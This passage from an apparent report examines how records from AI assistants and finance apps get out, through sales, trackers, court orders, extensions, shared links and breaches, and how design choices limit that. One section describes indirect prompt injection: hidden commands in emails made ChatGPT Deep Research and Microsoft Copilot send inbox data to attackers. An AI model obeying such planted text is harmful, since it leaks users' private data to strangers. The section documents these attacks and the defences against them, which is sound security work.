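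The same court gave final approval to Plaid's settlement of similar claims in July 2022 (Lieff Cabraser, *Plaid Financial Privacy Violations Class Action*). Plaintiffs in newer cases have struggled with the same problem as those in the Yodlee case. Kim dismissed a website-tracking claim in October 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any private information that the site collected (Inside Privacy, *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim*). A July 2026 ruling in a suit about Google's Gemini required facts about what the AI tool had done with the plaintiffs' data, not just what it could do (Inside Class Actions).

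If an assistant sold Dana's row of data under the code k7f2 instead of her name, she would have to learn of the sale and then prove that the file included her. The missing name would make this harder to prove.

### Whether such sales are worth allowing

The best argument for selling decision data is that researchers could use it to answer useful questions. In 2020 economists at Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, used companies' records to track how spending changed during the pandemic in different places and income groups, much faster than official surveys could. Unlike spending records, decision data includes the advice an assistant gave, so it might show whether people who follow advice to delay quitting a job end up better off.

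Most of this research doesn't require selling individual records. Opportunity Insights, for example, published figures for groups. Following the same people over time does require linked records, but researchers can analyse those inside a company's systems and take away only totals, as OpenAI's researchers did with data on jobs and education. And Yodlee's main customers were investors, who pay for information partly because others don't have it.

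Companies can also say that data sales keep services cheap. Yodlee's figures suggest revenue of roughly 40 cents per person per year, or $10 million divided by the 25 million people it reached. The figures come from different years, and Yodlee may not have sold data about everyone, so the true amount could be several times higher. At 40 cents, the start-up with 50,000 users would earn $20,000 a year, less than 1% of its $3 million in subscriptions. If decision data were worth ten times as much, the start-up could replace the income by charging each user 33 cents more a month.

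The argument is stronger for a free service with 200 million users, which would earn $80 million a year at Yodlee's rate. But a service of that size has alternatives, such as advertising. Within two months of the first test, ChatGPT's ads were earning at an annual rate of more than $80 million.

Legislators exempted de-identified data partly to give companies a reason to remove identifying details, and companies would have less reason to do so if they had to treat every dataset as personal. That is a good argument for keeping the exemption, but a seller still has to show that its data qualifies. Removing every obvious identifier may not be enough, since Yodlee's masking did that and experts still doubted that the data was anonymous.

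The industry responds to concerns about re-identification by saying that buyers have no interest in individuals. A person familiar with one investment firm told Cox that it cared only about large-scale trends. This is plausible, but a firm that wants only trends would lose little by buying totals instead of individual records. Even if the firm has no interest in individuals, an employee could look up a former partner, or a hacker could steal the file.

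The members of Congress were right that a notice in a bank's or app's policy does little to inform people. California's definition of consent excludes accepting broad terms of use. A seller can fix this by asking users for consent when they link an account and naming the kind of buyer. Fewer people would agree, and those who did might differ from the rest, so the statistics would be less representative. Researchers can correct some of this by weighting the results. Buyers should accept the bias that remains rather than receive data from users who were never asked.

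The hardest objection to answer is that lenders can use accurate group figures to charge everyone in a group more. Lenders already price by group, and this sometimes helps people whose groups turn out to be safer than expected. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, but not by occupation, so protection for hospital laboratory workers would have to come from the seller's contract.

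### A decision procedure for four products

A company can put any proposed sale through the same five steps:

1. **Source.** List the promises, contracts and laws that apply to the original records. Stop if any of them rules out the sale.
2. **Release test.** Test the exact file, figures or model that the buyer will receive, including against people who know the users.
3. **Legal test.** Write down which definition the product meets in each place where users live, and why.
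4. **Buyer's use.** Work out what the buyer could do to individual users and to groups. Ban harmful uses and re-identification in the contract, and check that the buyer complies.
5. **Notice.** Tell users in the product before the sale, and let them refuse.

Suppose the start-up considers selling four products based on users' questions about quitting a job. In an average month, 500 of its 50,000 users, or 1%, ask such a question. Its contract with Plaid may forbid the resale of bank data, so it would have to settle whether resale is allowed before building any product that uses bank transactions.

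| Product | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Person-level rows with codes | Don't sell | Approved researchers may study the rows inside the company's systems if users opt in; only tested totals leave |
| Weekly counts by postcode | Don't sell in this form | Use larger areas and longer periods, and add noise |
| Noisy national statistics | Can sell | Set a yearly privacy limit per person, cover all releases with it, and ban use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs |
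| Model trained on the decisions | Sell only if it passes tests for leaking personal data | Train on a few fixed fields instead of chats; restrict use as for the statistics; agree what happens if a regulator orders deletion |

**Person-level rows** fail at the second step. Dropping the code and rounding the amounts would help, but Dana's row would still reveal her job, her plan and her timing. The start-up could ask users for permission to sell the rows as personal information. It would then have to stop saying that it doesn't sell data, and selling the rows to a lender could make the start-up a consumer reporting agency.

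**Weekly counts by postcode** can reveal information about one person even though they are totals. The United States has roughly 33,000 populated ZIP code areas, so the start-up has an average of 1.5 users in each. About 125 people a week would ask about quitting, so nearly every count would be zero or one. A count of one in Dana's ZIP code is a record about one person, and it could fail California's test for aggregate data.

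A service with 50 million users would have about 1,500 users and four questions a week in each area. With a yearly epsilon of 0.5, the noise on each weekly count would average 104, too much for counts of about four to be useful. The service could instead sell quarterly counts by state. A state with a million of its users might have 30,000 people asking in a quarter, and the noise would average only 8.

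**National statistics** work even for the start-up. Under the same yearly limit, a monthly count of about 500 would usually be within 72 of the true figure, so a buyer could detect a rise to 700 but not to 530. These figures should meet California's definition of aggregate data, the federal exclusion and the GDPR's standard for anonymity. The main danger comes later, when a valued client asks for the same figures broken down by employer or for people on medical leave. The start-up should treat each such request as a new product and start again from the first step.

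**A trained model** can range from a short formula to a copy of what users wrote. A formula with ten numbers that predicts whether someone will delay quitting, fitted to 50,000 people's incomes and savings, would reveal very little about Dana. A language model trained on the conversations might reproduce her words. California's definition of personal information now includes "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", so selling such a language model could itself count as selling personal information. In Europe, the EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it.

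Training with differential privacy would limit what the model could reveal. The start-up should also try to extract known users' details from the model before selling it. Even a model that leaks nothing can harm people who never used the service. For example, a lender could enter an applicant's bank records and get a prediction that she is about to quit her job, so the contract has to forbid that use. If the start-up obtained the training data deceptively, the FTC could order it to delete the data and the models it built, and the buyer might lose what it paid for.

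### Whether AI assistants sell decision data now

OpenAI discloses no sale of decision data in its privacy policy or its pages on Finances, ads and Signals. Anthropic describes giving aggregate results to outside researchers but doesn't describe selling them. These are the companies' own accounts. OpenAI's promise not to sell data doesn't cover aggregated or de-identified data, which leaves it free to sell such data under that promise but isn't evidence that it has. No sale of this data from ChatGPT or Claude has been confirmed.

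Companies have sold people's conversations with AI assistants they don't operate, according to the security firm Koi. It reported in December 2025 that browser extensions with more than eight million users were copying chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services and passing them to a data broker.

The Yodlee case suggests that the lack of a confirmed sale is only weak evidence that no data has been sold. According to Wesch's complaint, Yodlee had been selling data for at least a year before the Journal's report, and people who linked their accounts through an app had little chance of finding out. Stronger evidence of a sale would be a marketplace listing like Yodlee's, a contract with a buyer, or a line for data sales in an operator's financial statements.

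## How records get out without being sold

Records can get out even when a company keeps its promise never to sell data. Tools on its website may send parts of a conversation to other companies, a court may order it to hand over millions of chats, and an intruder may copy its database. Users also expose their own chats, often without knowing it, through browser extensions they install and links they share.

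### Trackers on chatbot websites

Most commercial websites load small programs from other companies to count visitors, report errors, run a help button or measure whether an ad worked. These trackers can collect information about the page they run on, such as which news article someone is reading, and a chatbot's page contains the user's conversation.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Davis, tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, *Tracking Conversations*, 2026). The team opened a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the Chrome browser sent until the reply was complete. They decoded the traffic and searched it for the prompt, the reply, the chat's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email address,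 as well as hashed versions of these.

Seventeen of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini sent data to Google Analytics, but this didn't count as outside contact because Google owns both. A company with its own analytics business can therefore do well on this measure without collecting less data.

| What left the browser | Chatbots | Example of a recipient |
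|---|---|---|
| Readable text from the prompt and the reply | 3: ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt | Microsoft Clarity, which records what visitors see on a page |
| The conversation's web address or ID number | 15 | Advertising and analytics tools from Meta, Google and others |
| A readable name or email address | At least 6, including Claude, Mistral and Character.AI | Intercom, which runs customer support windows |
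| A hashed email address | At least 2: Perplexity and SeaArt | Singular, which measures advertising, and TikTok |

The three chatbots in the first row used session replay, which lets a site's operator watch a reconstruction of a visit. Clarity received the question, much of the answer, and the user's name and email address, because they all appeared on the page. Genspark also sent the full prompt to Google Maps to draw a map.

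A conversation's web address reveals less, because an outsider usually can't open the chat without the user's login. The outsider can still tell that several visits were to the same conversation. The count of 15 seems to include Gemini, which sent the data only to other Google services, so 14 may be a fairer count.

Claude put words from the prompt into the page title, which Intercom collected. Intercom also received the user's name, email address and account ID when the page loaded, even if the user never opened the support window. If Dana had asked Claude her question that month, a title such as "Quitting a job in March" could have reached Intercom along with her name. Intercom is probably a service provider under California law, which would make this neither a sale nor sharing. SeaArt's transfer of a hashed email address to TikTok looks more like the advertising arrangement in the Sephora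 case.

All 20 privacy policies mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight named none of the outside companies that the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity, which received the conversations. Claude's policy listed many of the companies and described what they receive. The paper mentions no response from any of the chatbot companies. Some of them may have changed their settings since April.

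The team repeated the test on the seven chatbots with a private or temporary mode, using that mode, and found no names, email addresses or chat content going to outside companies. The result probably makes private mode look slightly safer than it is, because the researchers began recording only once the private chat had started and would have missed anything the page sent while loading.

The study used one short prompt per chatbot and covered websites, not phone apps. It recorded only what the browser sent, so it could detect data going directly to an outside company but couldn't rule out that a chatbot's servers passed data on later. For example, Copilot sends its Clarity data to a Microsoft address, and ChatGPT sent data to its own site that included fields used by two analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig, but the recordings don't show whether any of that data went further.

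Most of these leaks come from default settings that an engineer can change. Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping prompts out of page titles, removing chat IDs from the addresses that trackers collect, and masking text in session replay. The budgeting start-up with 50,000 users could go further and load no advertising or replay tools on any page that shows a balance or a conversation.

### The New York Times case

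The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence that the chatbot repeats their work, and complained that OpenAI was deleting those conversations.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI had to store a copy separately instead of erasing it within the usual 30 days. Lightcap (2025) wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that only a small legal and security team could open these copies. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products, but not Enterprise or Edu customers.

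OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who refused in June to narrow the order. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). But someone like Dana might delete a chat simply because it mentions her health.

The two sides later agreed that, from 26 September 2025, OpenAI would no longer have a general duty to save new chats. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also continue to save chats from accounts linked to website domains that the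 publishers listed. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

The publishers also wanted to read chats, and first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute eventually centred on a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew these at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole de-identified sample, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

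Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning would apply equally to a conversation about debt or illness.

A user's chance of being in the sample depended on how much they used ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If it drew the sample from 40 billion conversations, each would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, and someone with 500 conversations would have had about a 22% chance that at least one went to the publishers' lawyers. Dana's December 2026 chats fall outside the period the sample covers.

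The two sides then fought over how much to remove from the text. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. It says that access controls limit what the publishers can copy or print. Those controls matter because most people in the AGENTDOXX interviews were still identifiable after their names were masked.

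In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and anonymous, and reports that the parties were to settle the privacy terms in a confidential conference. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023 to study how ChatGPT repeats text, and had already removed identifying details. A user who later deleted a chat would have had little reason to suspect that a copy existed.

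The publishers also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million that were due to be in the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users' chats were deleted as they had asked, despite the order, but users cannot tell which chats survived.

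By November 2026, both sides had asked Stein to decide the main copyright question without a trial. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one for every 830,000 chats. The publishers argue that deletions and substitutions skewed the sample, and they want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it.

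Other AI companies face the same risk. According to OpenAI's page on the case, Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in separate litigation. A company can contest a court order but can't ignore it, so its best protection is to store less. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because it never stored their prompts or replies.

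### Subpoenas and warrants for one person's chats

The publishers wanted chats in bulk and didn't care who wrote them, but an investigator or a lawyer in an ordinary case usually wants the chats of one named person.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how companies disclose the messages they store for other people. Police can use a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, to get a user's name, payment details and login times. They generally need a search warrant for the messages themselves, and OpenAI's policy requires one for chats. Congress wrote the Act with email and computer storage in mind, and it is less clear how it applies when one side of the conversation is the company's own software.

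Investigators can also start with a chat and ask who wrote it. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. A suspect had told an undercover agent about ChatGPT prompts, and the government asked OpenAI for details of the account used to write them.

In a civil case, the Act generally stops a private party from getting message contents directly from the company that stores them, but the other side's lawyers can ask the user for them. If Dana divorced, her husband's lawyer could request her conversations about money. If she claimed that the hospital had pushed her out because of her medical leave, its lawyers could ask for the chat in which she was already planning to quit. Once she expected a lawsuit, a court could penalize her for deleting the chat.

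A conversation with an AI assistant about a legal problem isn't confidential in the way that a conversation with a lawyer is. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had created with Claude.

The company might tell a user about a request for their records, unless a court has ordered it not to. OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests, which show roughly how common they are, but users can't tell from them whether their own records were requested.

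### Browser extensions

An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser. Many extensions have permission to read every page the user opens. Encryption protects a chat on its way to the AI company, but these extensions can read it on the user's screen, where it is plain text.

The eight extensions in Koi's report on the sale of AI chats included Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with about six million Chrome users. Koi found that a version released on 9 July 2025 began copying AI conversations by default. Existing users received the change through an automatic update. The extension copied prompts, replies, conversation IDs and times, even with the VPN switched off, and users could stop the copying only by uninstalling it.

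The publisher's privacy policy said it collected AI prompts and disclosed them for marketing analytics. But the extension's listing in Google's store said the publisher did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, and Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge. Someone who chose it from the store for extra privacy would have had little reason to read the policy.

In January 2026, another security firm, OX Security, described two extensions that imitated a genuine AI sidebar and had about 900,000 users between them. The extensions sent ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes. Google withdrew the Featured badge it had given one of them. OX warned that criminals could sell the data but did not document a sale.

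AI extensions from established companies can leak data too. Jazlan and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found such extensions sending prompts and the contents of web pages to trackers. Some of them worked on that audit. If Dana used an extension like that on her bank's site, it could expose her account page even if she had linked nothing to ChatGPT.

An AI company can do little about software on a user's computer, and it breaks no promise when the maker of a browser extension sells the chats. Dana can protect herself by using a separate browser profile with no extensions for her bank and her assistant.

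### Shared links that search engines found

The "share" button in a chatbot creates a copy of a conversation at a web address that anyone can open. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box to make their chats discoverable, but some chats contained such personal details that the users had probably misunderstood the option. OpenAI removed it on 31 July and asked search engines to remove the results. Within days, 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, copies that OpenAI's change could not remove.

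xAI's chatbot had a larger problem. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button published them without warning users that search engines could list them. The following month, Forbes found several hundred Claude conversations in Google, although Anthropic said that it blocked search engines from crawling shared chats. Such a block doesn't always work, because a search engine can still list an address that it finds on another website.

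If Dana posted a link to her conversation on a forum to ask whether the advice was sound, her manager could recognise her even without her name. She could send her sister a screenshot of the reply instead, with the personal details cropped out. If she has already shared a link, she should delete it in ChatGPT's settings, though that won't affect copies other people have made.

### Breaches at apps, vendors and lenders

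AI companies also depend on the security of their suppliers. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company whose analytics software OpenAI used on its website for developers. The data included developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November and stopped using Mixpanel. The harm was limited mainly because Mixpanel never received any conversations. A similar attack on a company that held session replays of chats could have done much more harm.

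Many smaller apps sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and keep their own copies of the conversations. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a badly configured database at one of them, Chat & Ask AI, had given a security researcher access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app's maker, Codeway, fixed the fault within hours of hearing from the researcher. The model developer's security could not have prevented the leak, because the messages were in the app's own database, and the same would be true of a leak from the database of the start-up with 50,000 users.

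In the third case, Prosper, which makes personal loans online, discovered in September 2025 that someone had run unauthorised searches on its customer and applicant databases. Have I Been Pwned, a site that tracks breaches, counted 17.6 million email addresses in the stolen data, along with Social Security numbers, incomes and credit details. Prosper found no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' accounts or funds but, as with a read-only link, personal information was exposed even though the money was protected.

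An intruder can read one person's records by taking over their account, without breaching the company. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, said in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that an intruder in a ChatGPT account could see the owner's balances, debts, goals and financial history together. Her advice includes turning on multi-factor authentication and logging out of other sessions.

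### Hidden instructions in emails and web pages

An assistant that can read email or browse the web can also leak data by following a stranger's instructions. A language model receives the user's request and any text it looks up as one sequence of words. Developers train it to treat the user's words as instructions and the rest as information, but it sometimes mistakes one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a web page or email, for example in white text on a white background. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

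The software developer Simon Willison has described three conditions that make this kind of theft possible. The assistant must have access to private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and have some way to send information out. Dana's bank link meets the first condition and could meet the second, since other people write the notes on some payments. If she also connects her email and lets the assistant open web pages, the assistant may meet all three.

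In September 2025, the security firm Radware showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can read a user's Gmail, leak personal data. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a test account. When the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails, the tool read the message, found personal details elsewhere in the inbox and sent them to an address the researchers controlled. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer would not have detected the leak. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published its findings.

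Another firm, Aim Security, had reported a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that June. That attack also began with a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither involved bank data. But a real attack would be hard for victims to notice, because the assistant might give a normal answer while sending the data elsewhere.

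Companies can reduce the danger by limiting which addresses an assistant may contact and asking the user to approve each outgoing message. They also train models to ignore commands in the material they read. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams. Removing one of Willison's three conditions is a more dependable defence. An operator could block web access and outgoing email in any conversation that has loaded bank data. Dana could do something similar by connecting her bank to one assistant and her email to another.

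### Which routes a no-sale promise covers

The table assumes that the assistant's operator has promised not to sell personal data, as California law defines a sale.

| Route | Who receives the records | How it comes to light | What limits it | Does the promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sells chats to a data broker | The broker and its clients | Leaked documents, marketplace listings or lawsuits | The promise and the law | Yes |
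| Advertising trackers | Advertising and social media companies | Recordings of browser traffic | Removing the trackers; blocking them in the browser | Only if the operator gets something of value for the data |
| Support, analytics and replay tools under contract | Service providers | Recordings of browser traffic; the privacy policy | Masking text; sending fewer fields | No |
| Court order in a lawsuit against the operator | The other side's lawyers and experts | Public court records | Storing less; de-identification and access controls | No |
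| Subpoena or warrant | Police or other investigators | A notice to the user, or evidence in a case | Storing less; requiring a warrant for chats | No |
| Browser extension | The extension's maker and its buyers | Security research | Removing the extension | No, even if the extension's maker sells the chats |
| Shared link | Anyone with the link, including search engines | A web search | Not sharing; deleting the link | No |
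| Breach or account takeover | The intruder, and anyone who gets a copy | A breach notice or an unfamiliar login | Security measures; deleting old records | No |
| Hidden instructions | The attacker | Security research or the operator's logs | Separating private data from web and email access | No |
| Sale or failure of the company | The new owner | A notice or bankruptcy filing | Terms that bind the new owner | Usually not |

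## Writing privacy commitments that hold

A company that wants people to trust it with their finances can promise much more than "we do not sell your data". Users also need to know how easily the company, or a future owner, could go back on its promises.

### What it would take to break a promise

The table ranks commitments from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | What the company has to do to break it | What might stop it |
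|---|---|---|
| A statement in a blog post or interview | Change its mind | Bad publicity, or a deception case |
| A privacy policy it can change | Post a new version and notify users | The same |
| A contract term that needs fresh consent to change | Persuade each user to agree, or breach the contract | Lawsuits by users |
| A duty owed to a regulator | Disobey a law or order | Inspections and penalties |
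| A design in which the company cannot read the data | Build and release different software | Researchers who notice; older data may stay unreadable |

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort". ChatGPT had ads by February 2026, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to change course.

Statements outside the formal policy may also carry little weight in court. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025, had repeatedly assured customers on its website that they controlled their genetic information. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had to decide whether selling the data was consistent with the company's privacy policy. He counted only the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. A company that means what it says on its website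 should also put it in the policy, and preferably in the contract.

A contract helps only if users can enforce it, and the plaintiffs in the Yodlee case couldn't show that the company had collected their transactions. A regulator can demand a company's records and act for all its users at once. But a bank that buys software and has the right to inspect the supplier may be harder to defy than a regulator with too few staff.

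A company can also abandon a design that protects privacy. On 8 May 2026, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, from Instagram's direct messages. Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that five days later Meta announced an AI chat in WhatsApp that it says it cannot read. But removing encryption takes new software, which outsiders can notice, and doesn't give the company the keys to old messages. Christakis (2026) calls such protection "constraint-based" rather than "promise-based" in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

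### Collecting less and keeping less

To answer Dana's question about quitting, an assistant needs her monthly pay, her monthly spending and her savings. If she makes 60 payments a month, two years of transactions contain 1,440 rows. The budgeting start-up could calculate the three figures on its own server and send the AI company only those and her question. The AI company would not learn where she shops. If she later asked about her pharmacy spending, the start-up could send just those rows.

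An app can also process data on the user's phone. Apple runs simpler AI tasks on the device and sends harder ones to its servers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. A budgeting app could likewise sort Dana's payments into categories on her phone. But Plaid, which links the app to her bank, normally delivers account data to the app's server. To keep her data from the start-up entirely, Dana would have to download her statements from the bank and import them herself.

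Under a zero-retention agreement, the AI company doesn't store prompts or replies once it has answered. It can still read them while processing them, and users can't check whether it complies, so the protection depends on the contract rather than the system's design. But a new owner can't sell text that the company never stored. The agreement doesn't cover the start-up's own conversation log, which also needs a deletion schedule.

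Many companies say they encrypt stored data, but they usually hold the key. A company can instead let the user hold it. The user's phone creates the key and encrypts each conversation before uploading it, so the server stores text that the company can't read. A new phone gets the key from the old one or from a recovery code. Confer, an AI assistant from the founder of the messaging app Signal, syncs chats between devices even though its creators can't unlock them, according to TechRadar's *Signal’s founder is taking on ChatGPT*.

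User-held keys protect a saved conversation, but a large language model needs readable text to write a reply. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) note that existing workarounds either made the answers worse or were several orders of magnitude slower. They explored confidential computing instead.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses a sealed-off part of a server, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip is designed to stop the server's own operating system and administrators from reading what is inside. Meta's new chat, Incognito Chat, works this way. If Dana typed her question and her three figures into it, these steps would follow:

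1. Her phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see her internet address but can't read her message. Meta's gateway receives the encrypted message without her address.
2. The chip in Meta's server produces a signed statement, called a quote, that identifies the exact code running in the enclave. This is remote attestation.
3. Her phone checks the quote against a public log of approved versions. If the code doesn't match, the phone refuses to send the message.
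4. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts her message with it.
5. The enclave decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the enclave encrypts the reply and erases its working copy.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system behind this, which Meta first built for tasks such as summarising messages. Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, and says administrators cannot get into the running software. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and has since extended it to Google's data centres. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices trust only versions that Apple has approved. When Apple announced the extension, it said all the protections would be phased in during a summer preview. A company that advertises a system like this should say which protections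 are already working.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. An approved program could send an advertising system one word about the topic of each chat. Christakis and Swire conclude that Meta can't use these chats for ads, but they assume that no such information leaves the enclave. Meta's public documents don't address ads explicitly, so someone independent has to read the code. Meta also writes the phone app, which handles Dana's question before encrypting it.

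The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 faults in Meta's system, eight of them severe, including one that could have let a compromised server read protected memory. Meta fixed the eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days reviewing the message-summary feature. It confirmed that the feature kept no messages, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not working together. Both reviews came before Meta announced Incognito Chat, so they are better evidence about the underlying system than about the chat product.

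Google also hired NCC Group to review "selected aspects" of its system, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The reviewers found that someone who studied the timing of traffic through the relay could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, which makes it hard to match a request to a person. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the chips' protection, as Meta acknowledges. Even so, an attacker has to defeat the hardware or the code to read a chat in an enclave, whereas an employee with the right permissions can read an ordinary chat log.

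### What each design costs

| Design | Who can still read the data | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | The company and its AI supplier can read whatever remains | Answering questions about old or detailed spending |
| Processing on the device | Anyone who unlocks or hacks the phone; the aggregator, if there is a bank link | Answering difficult questions with a small model; using several devices |
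| Zero retention | The AI supplier while it processes each request; the app, if it keeps its own log | Memory; investigating complaints |
| Keys the user holds | Whoever runs the model, while it writes a reply; the company can also see account details and times of use | Recovering a lost account; sending alerts while the phone is off |
| Confidential computing | Anyone who defeats the hardware or finds a flaw in the code | Memory; fixing errors; spotting misuse |

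Memory is the biggest loss for a money assistant. Incognito Chat forgets everything when the user leaves, so Dana would have to enter her figures again each time. The start-up could avoid this by combining two of the designs. It would store her spending history encrypted with a key that only her phone has, and the phone would send the relevant part to an enclave with each question. But without the key, the server couldn't check her balance overnight and warn her about a bill. Her bank and Plaid would still have their own copies.

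A company that can't read chats also can't review them for dangerous advice or use them as training data. Meta runs automatic safety filters inside the enclave and lets users report a conversation, which sends it to Meta. But a company without access to chats has very little to hand over if it receives a subpoena, and little in its records for an intruder to steal.

The start-up doesn't have to build all of this. It could begin by sending totals instead of transactions, signing a zero-retention agreement and deleting its own logs after 90 days.

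### What audits and certificates examine

Many companies support their promises with security reports and certificates. OpenAI tells users that Plaid is certified to the international standards ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 and complies with SOC 2.

| Document | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's controls meet set criteria. Security is compulsory; availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional | Many reports don't cover privacy at all |
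| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for finding and managing security risks | The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers |
| ISO 27701 certificate | Whether it has a similar system for personal data, including records of why it uses the data and who receives it | The company may still disclose data if it follows its procedures and the law |

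A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Both are reports by an accounting firm rather than certifications, so calling a company "SOC 2 certified" isn't quite accurate.

None of these documents proves that a company doesn't sell data. Suppose a budgeting app sells its users' transactions to an investment fund, describes the sale in its privacy policy, encrypts the files and logs every download. It could pass a security audit because it handles the sale securely. Even when an audit covers privacy, it mostly checks whether the company follows its own policy and procedures. Plaid's certificates also don't cover the app that receives the data from Plaid.

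A company that wants proof can hire an accounting firm to test the claim directly. The firm could trace every source of income to a contract, list each outside company that received user data in the past year, and check what the company got in return. The firm would be looking for hidden deals, though it could still miss one.

### How a company's plans can undo its promises

The simplest way for a company to undo a privacy promise is to change its policy. 23andMe updated its privacy statement 22 times after 2007, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). Its notice for Californians once said in bold type that it did not sell personal information, but the company removed that line in December 2022. Customers who rarely logged in may never have noticed. OpenAI similarly removed its statement that it did not share personal data in April 2026.

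A company that starts showing ads has a new reason to use data it already holds. If a budgeting app introduces ads in its fifth year, it can target users based on four years of their spending. It can do this without selling the data, so a privacy promise made before the company had ads needs to cover the company's own use of the data.

An acquisition can go well for users. In April 2026 OpenAI hired the team behind Hiro, an app in which people entered their salary, debts and spending to compare financial plans. Hiro closed on 20 April and gave users until 13 May to export their data before deleting it all. None of the data would go to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a personal AI CFO*. OpenAI opened Finances in ChatGPT two days after the deletion date.

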